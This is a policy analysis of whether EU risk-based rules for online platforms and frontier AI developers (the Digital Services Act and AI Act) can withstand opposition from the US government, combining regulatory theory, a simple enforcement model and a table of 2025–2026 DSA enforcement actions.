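# Political durability of risk-based rules for US-based frontier AI developers

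## The rules, the companies and the dispute

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them and also sell them abroad, so they have to follow other governments' rules as well as their own government's. Some of the strictest foreign rules are in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. Its rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

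A developer's *home state* is the country where it is based, here the United States. A *host regulator* is a foreign authority that supervises the developer because it sells into that authority's market. For the AI Act's rules on models, the host regulator is the European Commission, the EU's executive, acting through its AI Office. Disputes arise when the home state objects to the host regulator's demands.

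*Political durability* is how well a rule holds up when a powerful government opposes it. The three tests are whether legislators keep the rule in law, whether the regulator enforces it, and whether companies obey it. A rule can pass one test and fail another. A parliament may keep a statute while officials quietly stop opening cases. A regulator may fine a company that then contests the fine for years without changing its product. Companies may also keep following an unenforced rule because undoing the changes they made to comply would cost more than keeping them.

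The evidence for the three tests is uneven. Statutes are public and regulators publish most of their formal decisions, but proof of compliance often comes from the company itself. Changes to a law's text can also be hard to interpret. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation, but legislators can want simpler rules for domestic reasons as easily as foreign ones.

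Enforcement of the AI Act against model developers began only months ago, so most of the evidence about American pressure comes from an older law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which governs online platforms and search engines. Both laws are *risk-based*, meaning that a company must find and reduce the risks of its own product, with effort scaled to the risk, rather than follow a list of required acts, as under an older style of law.

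### How the Digital Services Act works

The heaviest DSA duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission designates each of these services as a "very large" platform or search engine. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists among the designated companies American ones such as Meta, X, Google and LinkedIn, Chinese ones such as TikTok and Temu, and European ones such as Zalando and Booking.com. Nearly half of the designated companies are not American, though some of the American ones run several services.

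What happens next follows a yearly cycle, which the adopted text published by the Council of the EU lays down in detail. Under Article 34, the company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. It does so at least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Four groups of risk are compulsory:

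- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

The company has to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and whether its recommender system, content moderation, terms of use, advertising or data practices make the risk worse. It must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request. Under this system of *self-assessment*, the company rates its own risks and the regulator reviews the result.

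Article 35 requires the company to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The article lists eleven examples, such as redesigning an interface, testing algorithms or adding age checks, but these are optional because measures "may include" them. Suppose a video platform finds that its recommender system is spreading false voting instructions before an election. It could change the ranking, mark faked videos, give its moderators more staff, or combine these measures. The company chooses, and the Commission may later decide that the choice was inadequate. The company must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights. These include freedom of expression, so a platform that deletes too many lawful posts creates a new risk that it must then assess.

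Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, and their fee must not depend on the result. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the company has a month to set out what it will do. It may decline a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative it has adopted.

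The cycle ends with the Commission, which can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to explain its algorithms. If it suspects a breach, it sends the company *preliminary findings*, a formal statement of the suspected breach and the remedies it is considering, and the company may reply. The case can then end in binding commitments, which amount to a settlement, or in a *non-compliance decision*, the final finding of a breach, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also close the case.

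Nearly every step requires judgement, and scholars disagree more about whether this is tolerable than about whether it is true. Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes them as an important step towards transparency. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first overview as largely a compilation of what others had reported. If that is right, companies still have little official guidance on what counts as enough.

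Griffin, in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, goes further and treats the whole process as a struggle for political power in which the parties contest what counts as a risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, review similar criticism. Some critics argue that an open-ended list exposes interpretation to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms. By their account, the legal scholar Palumbo asks how much political *discretion* the EU has handed over, and to whom. Discretion here means a regulator's freedom to decide what counts as a breach, whom to pursue and when. None of this work is mainly about Washington, but a regulator with that much discretion is an obvious target for pressure from anyone who wants lenient enforcement.

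### The parallel duties on AI models

The EU AI Act has a similar design for its class of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, from development through use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

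Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" are vague. A voluntary Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and which appeared in July 2025, provides some of the missing detail. Providers may rely on the Code to show compliance, and those that don't must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's procedure as a loop. The developer identifies possible risks, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. Every developer must follow this procedure for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

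The developer, like a platform under the DSA, assesses itself first. Article 55 has no counterpart to the DSA's compulsory annual audit, so oversight depends more on the AI Office's ability to check what a developer tells it.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The DSA and the AI Act use "systemic risk" to mean different things. The DSA lists systemic risks in Article 34 without defining the term, and its duties depend on how many people use a service. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a risk as systemic if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses that build products on the model). That impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

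What counts as systemic risk depends on how the word "specific" is read. Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a wider reading, but they think the prevailing one covers only the risk that the most advanced models add. On that reading, if an older model gives a would-be attacker about as much help as a new one, the danger does not count as systemic, however serious it is. They regard this as a mistake, since a model could lose its classification simply because better ones had appeared, even while people went on using it in the same way. The DSA avoids that problem, and on the whole they think it captures systemic risk better than the AI Act.

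In the dispute with Washington, the kind of harm a law covers matters more than the definition. The DSA's articles refer to elections and civic discourse. Three of the Code's four compulsory risks concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, and the fourth is manipulation. But the EU AI Act is not purely technical, because Recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble, mentions disinformation and the "dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" alongside biological weapons and self-replicating models. A recital guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself, but opponents of the Act can still quote it.

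On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's frontier models also fall under the AI Act, so the company will then have to assess risks under both laws. How far the DSA applies to the model itself is unsettled. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million European search users, but argue that the ordinary chat function might still count as a "related system" under Article 34. Even if it doesn't, they argue, an assessment could extend from training data to the way ChatGPT ranks and cites its sources.

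Recital 118 of the AI Act, which Hacker and colleagues discuss, also links the Act to the Digital Services Act (DSA). When a model is built into a very large platform or search engine, the AI Act's corresponding duties count as fulfilled unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Some AI risks may therefore reach the regulator through the DSA, which American officials already attack.

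### Two distinctions that people run together

Whether a rule is clear and whether it is technical are separate questions, though critics of the EU's approach often merge them by proposing "clear technical rules" instead. A *bright-line rule*, such as a numerical threshold or a deadline, is one that an official can find a company has broken with little judgement. A *discretionary rule* requires an assessment of whether the company did enough. A *technical rule* concerns testing, security, reporting or system design, and does not depend on what opinions anyone expresses. A *content-linked duty* depends on judging the effects of what people or systems say. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories.

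| | Technical | Content-linked |
|---|---|---|
| **Bright-line** | The threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute | A fixed deadline for removing notified illegal content |
| **Discretionary** | Adequate mitigation of the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks | Mitigation of risks to civic discourse |

The compute threshold is the nearest thing to a pure bright line. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the presumption is that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for a standard language model multiplies the number of its parameters by the number of text units, or tokens, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

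6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

No official has to form a view about politics to do that sum.

The threshold only determines which companies are presumed to owe the duties in Article 55. What those companies must do remains largely discretionary. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update that experts and EU governments were urging. The figure in the EU AI Act was still 10^25 after the July amendments. Because the Commission is responsible for revising the figure as technology changes, it regains some of the discretion that a fixed number removed.

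An incident-reporting deadline is a clearer example of a bright-line technical duty. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. There may be a dispute over whether an incident was "serious", but after that officials only need to count the days.

Cyber risk is also an example of a technical issue that requires discretion. It is hard to judge whether a developer has done enough to stop its model from helping with attacks, and competent engineers will disagree, but the judgment does not favor or penalize anyone's opinions.

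Content-linked rules also differ in how much judgment they require from the regulator. A law could require platforms to remove a post within 24 hours of a court ruling it illegal. Breach would be easy to prove, though the rule would still be about speech. Article 35 of the DSA sets no such deadline and refers only to "expeditious removal" where appropriate. Civic discourse is the most exposed case, because the regulator must judge both how speech affects public life and whether the company's response was good enough.

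Neither the DSA nor the AI Act fits a single category. The DSA also requires very large platforms to offer a recommender option that does not use profiling, and to keep a searchable archive of their advertisements until a year after each one last ran. These duties are technical and fairly clear-cut, whereas the AI Act's harmful-manipulation risk leans towards regulating content. An analysis of what a foreign government attacks and what it leaves alone therefore has to consider each duty separately.

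### The transatlantic dispute

The Commission issued its first DSA fine late in 2025, €120 million against Elon Musk's platform X, over breaches that included the design of its blue checkmarks. Just before Christmas, the US State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex". *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (Kaye, 2026) rejects the charge and denies that European regulators discriminate by viewpoint. Kaye knows the field as a former UN rapporteur on freedom of expression, but the piece is openly partisan and unlikely to persuade readers who already disagree. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported in September that the US Justice Department had applied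 to support X's attempt to get the EU's General Court to annul the case. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens.

The dispute raises three questions about rules for frontier AI developers. Can rules that rely on self-assessment and a regulator's judgement survive opposition from the companies' home state? Are bright-line rules, or technical ones, harder to attack as censorship? And what would the answers mean for a regulator that wants to enforce AI safety duties on developers based in another country?

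## What theories of regulation predict

Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about how precise a law should be and how far a government should limit its own future choices. Hardly any of them were thinking about a hostile foreign government, but their work is still the best place to start because it explains why legislators give regulators discretion and when officials abandon a rule they could enforce.

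### Rules, standards and principles

In law, a command is a *rule* if lawmakers fix its content in advance, like a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, and a *standard* if someone fills in the content later, like "drive at a reasonable speed". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as one about when to gather the information needed to set that content. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers must decide beforehand what to require. A standard takes more work to follow and apply, because each company has to guess what a regulator or court will later decide.

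On this reasoning, rules are worth writing when the same situation comes up often, as with a speed limit that applies to millions of drivers. Frontier AI has a handful of developers whose products change within months, so a detailed rule would cover few cases before it went out of date. On cost alone, standards seem better than rules for frontier AI.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A reporting timetable with different deadlines for different incidents is a complex rule, and "take adequate care" is a simple standard. Asking for simpler AI laws therefore doesn't necessarily mean asking for less discretion.

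Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, considered the same choice for frontier AI, using "principle" where Kaplow wrote "standard". In their comparison, rules are cheaper to enforce and leave regulators little discretion, but companies may comply superficially or look for loopholes, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. Principles stay current for longer and make developers, who know more than regulators, work out what safety requires. They also let a regulator treat companies differently according to their compliance records, but the considerable discretion they give regulators can lead to bias or arbitrariness.

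Treating companies more or less strictly according to their records is sensible within one country, but when a company is foreign, its home government can argue that the regulator is discriminating by nationality. A host regulator that is stricter with an American developer than with a European one has to show that the difference is due to their records, not their nationality.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, close oversight and a rapid build-up of expertise, and then moving towards rules as good practice emerges. (American nuclear regulation went the other way, from concrete rules towards principles.) They rest the advice on seven assumptions:

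- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are immature;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed ones;
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues write that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if any of their seven assumptions is wrong. None of the seven concerns political pressure, and the chapter does not cover the international side of regulation. But their advice depends on an eighth assumption, that the regulator is free to use its discretion as it thinks best. Some of the oversight they recommend is also harder to arrange from abroad. For example, they suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers'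 offices, which would be difficult if the offices were in a country whose government objected to the law.

More recent work also argues against rigid rules but does not fill this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that standards usually take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. The AI Act's ageing compute threshold is an example.

### Rules that make companies plan

The DSA and the AI Act rely on a kind of open-ended duty that *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) calls management-based. A regulator can prescribe a company's equipment or methods, limit the results of its work, such as pollution, or require it to plan. Under the third approach, management-based regulation, the company studies its own hazards, writes procedures to control them and keeps records that an inspector can check.

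American food safety law shows how this works. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to write a plan that maps their production, identifies the points where contamination could be stopped, sets a limit for each point and says what the plant will do when a reading exceeds it. Plants choose the limits and don't need advance approval for the plan, but the department can later find it inadequate.

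Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation suits industries where results are hard to measure and where companies differ from one another or change quickly. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because no one can directly measure how far a safeguard has lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and a method that suits this year's models may not suit next year's.

The approach also moves discretion to the company, as Coglianese and Lazer noted in their 2001 working paper. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on self-regulation. But the regulator still makes the final decision, so a home state that wants lenient treatment for its companies needs to influence only the regulator.

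Coglianese and Lazer model how that pressure affects a company's behaviour. In their model, a company first decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. Planning costs C<sub>p</sub>. Carrying out the plan brings a net payoff M, which may be negative and which the company learns only after planning. The expected penalty is P<sub>1</sub> for not planning and P<sub>2</sub> for making a plan but not carrying it out.

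Even without fines, some companies will plan if the expected payoff is greater than the cost of planning, and will implement the plan if M turns out positive. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a 10% chance of finding a process that saves $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the company plans if planning costs less than that. Other companies would not plan voluntarily but would act on what they found if they had to plan, so the regulator has to enforce only the planning. Massachusetts took this view in a law that requires firms to draw up plans to reduce toxic chemicals but not to carry them out.

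The difficult cases are those where M is negative, meaning a safeguard costs the company more than it earns. The company then adds the safeguard only if P<sub>2</sub> is larger than its loss. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer 30 and the expected penalty for omitting it is 40. The developer adds it. If foreign pressure leads the regulator to pursue half as many cases, the expected penalty falls to 20 and the developer drops the safeguard, even though the law is the same.

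Coglianese and Lazer assume for their analysis that the government wants to do what is best for society. A regulator with that aim may still hold back if it fears retaliation. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) renewed the case for management-based rules in AI, arguing that a flexible leash will work better than a fixed barrier. They acknowledge that a leash protects people only while someone keeps a firm grip on it. They were referring to human oversight in general, but the home state is also trying to make regulators lose that grip.

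### Why governments bind themselves

Economists have studied governments' inability to bind themselves to future policy most closely in public utilities. Once a telephone company has laid its cables, it cannot easily use them elsewhere. A government that wants votes can then hold prices at a level that covers the running costs but not the original investment, and the company will keep operating because some income is better than none. Investors foresee this and stay away, so the government would do better if it could make a promise about prices that it was unable to break.

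Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, describe how the water company Azurix paid almost $440 million for a concession in the Province of Buenos Aires in 1999. By the company's account, the province then broke a series of written commitments, and Azurix gave up the concession after about two years. Ordinary regulatory decisions were enough to make it leave, without the province seizing the company.

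Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different procedures could work so long as arbitrary official action was restrained by limits on the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing the system, and institutions able to enforce both. In some countries, a credible promise required an inflexible regime.

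The EU's rules for AI models provide those restraints unevenly. Courts can review the Commission's decisions. Amending the rules requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, though they did agree to the changes of July 2026. The limits on the Commission's discretion are much weaker.

Inflexible rules can become unsuitable as conditions change. Chile's 1982 electricity law, for example, set the real rate of return for calculating retail tariffs at 10%, regardless of interest rates. Spiller and Tommasi report that for such rules to emerge, politicians must disagree about an issue more sharply than economic and technological conditions vary. Early utility regulation met this condition because the main dispute was over who should pay. Frontier AI probably does not, because the technology changes so fast. A fixed list of required safety techniques would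 soon be harmful, whereas a deadline for reporting an incident or answering a complaint would remain suitable for longer. If legislators want to bind a regulator in this field, it is safer to fix procedures than technical requirements.

A government can also commit itself through other institutions. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attributed British commitment to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, supported by several weak restraints that reinforced each other. Trillas and Montoya, in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, studied telecoms regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that measures based on law alone gave a partly distorted picture of regulators' independence. Telephone networks reached more people where regulators were independent both in law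 and in practice.

All of this research concerns governments tempted to take too much from companies, whereas a host regulator under foreign pressure is tempted to ask too little of them. The two problems have the same structure because in both, an official has good reason to promise firmness beforehand and good reason to break the promise when keeping it becomes hard. But the utility studies did not test foreign threats, so the argument from here on is inference, and the evidence for it has to come from actual disputes.

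### The case that discretion is fragile

The argument runs as follows:

1. The host regulator can delay, narrow or drop a case without breaking the law.
2. Doing so costs it little, because outsiders can't easily tell a retreat from ordinary caution.
3. The home state knows this.
4. A threat costs the home state less than lenient treatment of its companies is worth to it.
5. Threats therefore pay, and the home state will keep making them.

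The first premise applies to bright-line rules as well as vague laws. A bright-line rule settles whether a company is in breach, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pursue the breach, just as police can choose not to fine a driver caught by a speed camera. To remove that choice, legislators would have to impose a duty to act, such as a deadline for opening or deciding a case.

A clear rule does change the second premise. If a developer must report a cybersecurity breach within five days and takes twelve, a regulator that does nothing will be expected to explain why. If the rule instead requires "adequate" safeguards, the regulator can say for years, perhaps truthfully, that it is still studying whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Visibility also matters in the utility literature, where Spiller and Tommasi observe that cooperation is harder to sustain when others cannot see or verify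 a player's moves.

A regulator could become more visible without changing the substance of its rules. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), on the supervision of frontier AI, proposes that supervisors record their decisions not to act and submit them to review, because "a power held and never used is the failure banking knows best". It also proposes publishing every override with the reason and the name of the person responsible. These measures would not prevent a regulator from retreating, but they would make it harder to do so unnoticed.

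The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. Tariffs raise prices at home, and people will eventually stop believing a government that repeatedly makes threats and never acts on them. But a threat that succeeds does little harm to the home state, because it never has to carry the threat out.

### The case that discretion helps a law survive

The opposite argument starts from the fact that some pressure is too strong to resist. If a home state threatens to withdraw military support or impose tariffs on whole industries, the host government may decide that no single case is worth the risk, however clear the law is. The important question is then how the regulator can retreat.

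A government that wants to yield to pressure has few ways to do so under a rigid rule. It can enforce the rule, suspend it or repeal it, and everyone can see which it chose, as when the EU suspended its emissions charges for long-haul flights. A repeal is hard to undo because passing the law again takes a new majority. Even a suspension shows other governments that enough pressure will work.

On one view, a flexible regime lasts because the regulator can lose a dispute without the regime being dismantled. A regulator with discretion can pursue the less serious charge first, accept a settlement, lower a fine or wait for an election. The law stays in place, the staff keep their expertise, companies keep filing their assessments, and the regulator can return to the case when the pressure eases.

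All of this depends on the regulator coming back, because otherwise the law survives only as text. The two arguments mostly concern different tests of political durability. Discretion could easily help a law remain in force while weakening its enforcement, so evidence for one argument need not count against the other.

### A worked example

A small model with illustrative numbers shows when binding the regulator makes a difference. Suppose that enforcing a rule is worth 10 to the host regulator. If it enforces, the home state retaliates with probability 0.5, and retaliation lowers the regulator's payoff by r. If it does not enforce, it loses c, for example through a lost court case, a parliamentary inquiry or public embarrassment.

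Enforcing is worth 10 − 0.5r on average, and not enforcing is worth −c. The regulator therefore acts if

r < (10 + c) / 0.5

If the regulator loses nothing by not acting, c = 0 and it acts when r is below 20. A binding duty to act that raised c to 8 would raise that limit to 36.

| Cost of retaliation (r) | Average value of enforcing | Without a binding duty (c = 0) | With a binding duty (c = 8) |
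|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.5 | Enforces | Enforces |
| 30 | −5 | Does not enforce | Enforces, since −5 is better than −8 |
| 50 | −15 | Does not enforce | Does not enforce, and fails openly |

At r = 30 only the bound regulator acts, as the fragility argument implies. At r = 50 neither acts, but the bound regulator visibly breaks its duty and loses 8 for doing so, while the unbound one can leave the case open. Binding changes the decision only for threats between 20 and 36, so much of the disagreement about discretion is about how large threats tend to be. If most fall inside that range, legislators should bind the regulator. If a home state can easily exceed it by linking an AI case to trade or defence, binding mainly leads to public defeats.

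At r = 30, the bound regulator is also worse off than the unbound one, with a payoff of −5 rather than 0. Being bound helps the regulator if the home state realises in advance that its threat will fail and so doesn't make it. The regulator then enforces without retaliation and gains the full 10. But this works only if the home state believes the duty is binding, which it won't if officials have ignored that duty before.

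The home state can also make retaliation more likely instead of more severe. With r fixed at 30, the unbound regulator gives way once the probability rises above one third, and the bound regulator once it reaches 60%. A home state that has recently carried out a threat may therefore find its next one more effective, even if it is no larger.

The ability to wait supports the case for flexibility. Suppose that r is 50 this year and falls to 15 next year, after a change of government. The unbound regulator waits, gets 0 this year and enforces next year for an average gain of 2.5. The bound regulator loses 8 this year. It can still make the same gain next year if legislators only suspended the rule, but if they repealed it, the regulator has no rule to enforce.

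### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is reputation. It covers a single dispute, whereas a home state and a host regulator meet repeatedly. Suppose that giving in today invites a threat in the next case, where the regulator would otherwise have enforced its rules without trouble. The regulator then loses another 10 by giving in, and the limit rises to 40 even without a binding duty, which is higher than it was with one. However, officials who will have left office before the next case may count only a fraction of that loss. If they count 3 of the 10, the limit is 26. Spiller and Tommasi make a similar point about domestic politics, where politicians who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain good policy without rigid rules only if they are patient.

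Courts can make enforcement more or less likely. They raise c if somebody can sue the regulator for doing nothing. If only the company facing a fine is likely to sue, courts restrain enforcement but put no pressure on a regulator that does nothing. The prospect of an appeal also makes enforcement less valuable. With a 30% chance that a court annuls the decision, enforcement is worth 7 instead of 10, and the limits fall from 20 to 14 and from 36 to 30. The bound regulator in the example would then no longer have a reason to act at r = 30.

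The model also treats the host as a single actor with one set of costs, but the EU has 27 member states, and retaliation hurts some more than others. A tariff on cars matters most to countries that export cars, so a home state can choose a target that divides the members. Division also protects a regulator, because it makes it harder for governments to agree on repeal. Spiller and Tommasi argue that agencies and courts tend to be more independent where political power is divided, for much the same reason. It is unclear which effect is stronger in the EU, and the answer may differ between amending a law, which needs broad agreement, and slowing down a case, which does not.

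Coglianese and Lazer expect companies to comply in some cases even when fines are zero, and some of the duties on frontier developers resemble those cases. For example, a developer has a commercial reason to stop thieves from copying its model, whatever the law requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that customers, investors and insurers could also press developers to meet audit standards until formal requirements exist. Where these motives are strong, developers' behavior could change very little even if a home state defeated the regulator. Compliance depends much more on the expected penalty when a safeguard delays a launch or makes a product less useful.

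### Predictions to test

If discretion is fragile, cases that need a lot of judgement should slow down or stall after threats from the company's home government, while cases about plain breaches should continue. The order in which a regulator closes its cases is weak evidence of this, because simple cases finish sooner anyway. A slowdown after a threat would be stronger evidence, especially if similar cases against companies from other countries continued as normal.

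If flexibility protects laws, discretionary regimes should survive pressure, and rigid ones should be more likely to be suspended or repealed. The regulator should also return to postponed cases once relations improve. If it repeatedly delayed cases over a long period and never returned to them, that would count against the argument, even if the law stayed in place.

None of these theories distinguishes rules about speech from rules about engineering, but the model can include the difference by varying the probability of retaliation. A government can probably win more support at home for retaliating over censorship than over a late incident report, so retaliation should be more likely when a duty is linked to content. In that case, American objections should concentrate on content-linked duties, including clear ones. If vagueness provokes the objections instead, open-ended technical duties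 should attract similar hostility.

When enforcement weakens, companies will probably keep writing risk assessments for longer than they keep paying for expensive safeguards, because assessments are cheap to produce and inspectors can easily see when they are missing. Published risk reports would then be poor evidence that a duty is still working. Expensive safeguards that a company kept after the threat of a fine had faded would be better evidence.

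## DSA enforcement: which duties have been enforced, and against whom

The Commission issued its first three fines under the DSA between December 2025 and July 2026. It fined X, an American company, for breaching transparency duties, and then Temu and AliExpress, two Chinese-owned marketplaces, for failing to assess or reduce risks properly. By 5 December 2026 it had not fined any American company over its risk assessments. The Commission may have enforced clearer rules against American companies and kept its more debatable judgements for others because it feared Washington. Or it may have found it easier to prove that toys are unsafe than that apps are addictive.

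The dates below come from the European Commission's list of its enforcement actions, last updated on 6 November 2026, and from its later announcements.

| Date | Company and home state | Duty | Type of duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Dec 2025 | X (US) | Non-deceptive design, advertising archive, data access for researchers | Mixed | Fine of €120 million; action plan accepted July 2026 |
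| 5 Dec 2025 | TikTok (China) | Advertising archive | Closer to bright-line | Binding commitments, no fine |
| 6 Feb 2026 | TikTok (China) | Risks of addictive design | Discretionary | Preliminary findings |
| 26 Mar 2026 | Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos (providers in Cyprus and Czechia) | Risk assessment and protection of minors | Discretionary | Preliminary findings |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Meta (US) | Risks to children under 13 | Discretionary | Preliminary findings |
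| 28 May 2026 | Temu (China) | Risk assessment | Discretionary | Fine of €200 million; action plan accepted October 2026 |
| 10 Jul 2026 | Meta (US) | Risks of addictive design | Discretionary | Preliminary findings |
| 20 Jul 2026 | AliExpress (China) | Risk assessment and mitigation | Discretionary | Fine of €550 million |
| 6 Nov 2026 | TikTok (China) | Risks of "rabbit holes" in the recommender system | Discretionary | Preliminary findings |
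| 30 Nov 2026 | Meta (US) | Tools for reporting illegal content and contesting moderation | Mixed | Binding commitments, no fine |
| 3 Dec 2026 | Meta (US) | Assessment and mitigation of scam advertising | Discretionary | Preliminary findings |

The table leaves out further preliminary findings against TikTok from July 2026. The Commission also opened cases against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com in 2026, but has not issued preliminary findings in any of them.

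The enforcement record is short. The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published nine days before the X fine, says the Commission was busy investigating but had not yet imposed a sanction. It attributes the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and also considers geopolitics.

### How clear were the rules that X broke?

X breached the DSA in three ways, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). Its paid blue checkmark misled users and left them more exposed to scams and impersonation. Any user could buy the checkmark without X verifying the account (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X's advertising archive was also too opaque and unreliable for researchers to study, and X failed to give researchers proper access to public data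 (Pingen, 2026).

These duties are technical in the sense used here because none of them depends on what opinions users express, but deciding whether a platform has complied can still require judgment. Everyone agrees that a very large platform must keep an advertising archive, and a platform without one would plainly be in breach. X had an archive, so the Commission had to decide whether it was good enough.

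X's corporate group is now challenging that judgement in court. According to the official notice of one case, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the parent company X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission added requirements that are not in the archive and data-access articles. On the checkmark, it argues that the Commission stretched a ban on distorting users' "free and informed decisions" to cover their general impression of the service. Although this finding concerns how X sells a badge, the company also argues that the Commission's reading conflicts with the DSA's aim of promoting free speech.

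A duty works as a bright line only when companies either comply fully or don't comply at all. If a company complies poorly, someone has to judge whether it did enough. The same would happen if an AI developer reported an incident by the deadline but left out most of the useful detail.

### What was wrong with the risk assessments

Temu's case is the clearest example of a regulator checking a company's assessment of its own risks. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Temu's 2024 risk assessment for relying on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about Temu itself. The assessment also failed to examine properly how recommendations and influencer promotions could spread illegal products.

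Besides reading the report, the Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products sold on Temu. A very high share of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high share of the baby toys posed medium or serious risks because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and product-safety authorities supported these findings. The Commission compared this evidence with Temu's assessment of the risk and concluded that the company had seriously underestimated it. Without the test purchases, the Commission would have had to rely much more on Temu's own account.

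AliExpress's problems went beyond the assessment. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company judged its moderation by a single flattering metric and never checked whether it had enough staff to review suspect listings. Illegal goods stayed on sale for weeks after they were flagged. Sellers listed products in the wrong category to avoid stricter checks, and AliExpress did not enforce its own penalties against repeat offenders. Its recommender system also showed illegal products to shoppers.

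The findings against Meta are only preliminary, but they describe similar weaknesses. The Commission called Meta's work on under-13s "incomplete and arbitrary", as quoted in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Meta had not given enough weight to outside evidence about how many young children used its services. In the scam case, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports.

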